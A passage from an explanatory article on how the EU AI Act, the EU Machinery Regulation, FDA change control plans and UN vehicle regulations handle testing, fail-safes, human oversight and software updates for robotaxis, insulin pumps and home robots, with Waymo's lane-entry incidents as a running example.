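The benefits and risks also fall on different people. Passengers benefit from fewer ordinary crashes, while road workers on night shifts bear more of the risk from cars that misread cones. The fleet's better overall safety is a good reason to keep it in service, but it doesn't justify leaving a known defect in place, especially when the company can avoid the danger by rerouting the cars.

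The average also combines many software versions, mostly reflects common kinds of driving, and covers a period that ended before the autumn incidents began. Specific failures become more frequent as a fleet grows, even if each car stays equally safe. Eleven incidents in 40 days is just under two a week. Waymo plans a fleet of 20,000 cars, according to Claims Journal. At the same rate per car, that fleet would enter closed lanes almost nine times a week.

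### Which rules apply to which product

American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards, which don't include a test of driving software. NHTSA therefore acts mostly after release, through crash reports, investigations and recalls, while states such as California control permits. European regulators and medical regulators require more before release.

Most product safety duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. Under the version adopted in 2024, AI in a medical device or a machine is high-risk if it is the product itself or a safety component, and if an outside body must assess the product. An insulin pump with a learned control program would normally qualify, but one with a simple fixed formula may not count as AI under the Act. For household robots, classification depends largely on whether machine learning performs a safety function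 or only plans the chores.

These articles largely don't apply to robotaxis. The Act leaves the regulation of cars to the EU's vehicle approval laws, and the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws.

Three articles of the Act correspond fairly closely to the three safeguards:

- **Testing (Article 9).** The manufacturer has to manage risks throughout the product's life, using data from its use. It must test the system before release against measures and thresholds that it set beforehand. The article doesn't require simulation or say how accurate a simulator must be.
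- **Fail-safe modes (Article 15).** The system has to cope with errors and faults as well as possible. The article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this, but doesn't make either compulsory.
- **Human oversight (Article 14).** People must be able to understand the system's limits, override it and interrupt it so that it halts "in a safe state". That wording suits a humanoid robot, which may fall if someone simply cuts its power. The article also covers people's tendency to trust automated output too much.

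Article 14 sets no maximum waiting time or minimum number of staff. A company could give its remote workers an excellent stop button and still leave hundreds of devices waiting for help.

The Machinery Regulation is more specific about robots. It provides for a supervisor who can stop an autonomous mobile machine remotely and who is warned of dangerous situations that need attention. It requires an outside assessment when a safety function depends on machine learning that changes its own behaviour. Osborne Clarke's *The regulation of consumer robotics* (2026) explains that manufacturers must also consider how such a machine may behave after it is sold. The regulation requires machines to keep a record of safety software versions for five years after each upload, which would help investigators establish what software a robot was running when it hurt someone.

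### Approving changes in advance

American medical law is the clearest on updates. Since the end of 2022, it has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application each time. FDA guidance for AI-enabled devices recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks.

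Suppose the maker of an insulin pump wants to retrain its glucose prediction program twice a year. Its plan could require each new version to pass the same simulated tests, perform at least as well on recent patient data that engineers did not use for training, and not increase the time patients spend with low blood sugar. The company could then release any version that meets these conditions. The plan would not allow it to release a version that fails them or to extend the pump to younger children.

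A similar plan might have exposed the school bus defect before release, but only if it required testing the full set of school bus scenarios after any change to prediction, including those in which another priority vehicle is waiting. Nobody outside Waymo knows whether its tests included such cases. Such a plan also can't cover hazards its writers don't foresee, so monitoring after release is still necessary.

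The AI Act similarly requires a new assessment after a substantial change to a high-risk system, but changes that the manufacturer planned and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial.

United Nations Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping and requires a car to give its driver time to take over. Regulation 156 covers software updates and requires manufacturers to have an approved process for tracking software versions and judging whether an update affects anything that regulators have approved. A broader regulation on automated driving, which a UN expert group endorsed in draft in January 2026, adds requirements for an audited safety management system, a documented safety case and monitoring of vehicles in use.

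| Rules | Testing | Fail-safe modes | Human role | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Tests against thresholds set in advance | Resilience to faults, possibly with backups | People can override and stop the system | New assessment for substantial, unplanned changes |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Risk assessment, with outside assessment in some cases | Faults must not create dangerous situations | A supervisor can stop autonomous mobile machines | Five-year record of safety software |
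| FDA change control plan | Test methods and pass marks for each planned change | Only if the planned change affects them | Users receive information about relevant changes | No new application for changes within the plan |
| UN Regulations 156 and 157 | Audit and physical tests | The car stops if the driver doesn't respond | Normally at least ten seconds to take over | Approved process for managing updates |

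### Which duties are in force

Many of the European duties had not begun by early December 2026. A March 2026 guide from Osborne Clarke gives 14 January 2027 as the start of the Machinery Regulation, but an official correction moved the date to 20 January. The guide gives 2 August 2027 for the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI in products, but by that March the European Commission had proposed a delay, potentially to August 2028. A manufacturer should take the deadline from the current legal text, not from older guides.

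The UN's broader driving regulation was due for a final vote in June 2026 and, if approved, would take effect around January 2027 in countries that adopt it. It would not bind Waymo's American service, because the United States doesn't approve vehicles under these UN regulations. UN Regulations 156 and 157 and the FDA's system for planned changes already apply.

Other EU rules cover home robots in the meantime. General product safety rules have applied since December 2024 and require manufacturers to monitor their consumer products and correct dangerous ones. A revised product liability law covers products sold from 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. If a manufacturer can't produce the required evidence after an injury, a court may presume that the product was defective. This gives manufacturers a financial reason to keep the logs and test results for every version they release.
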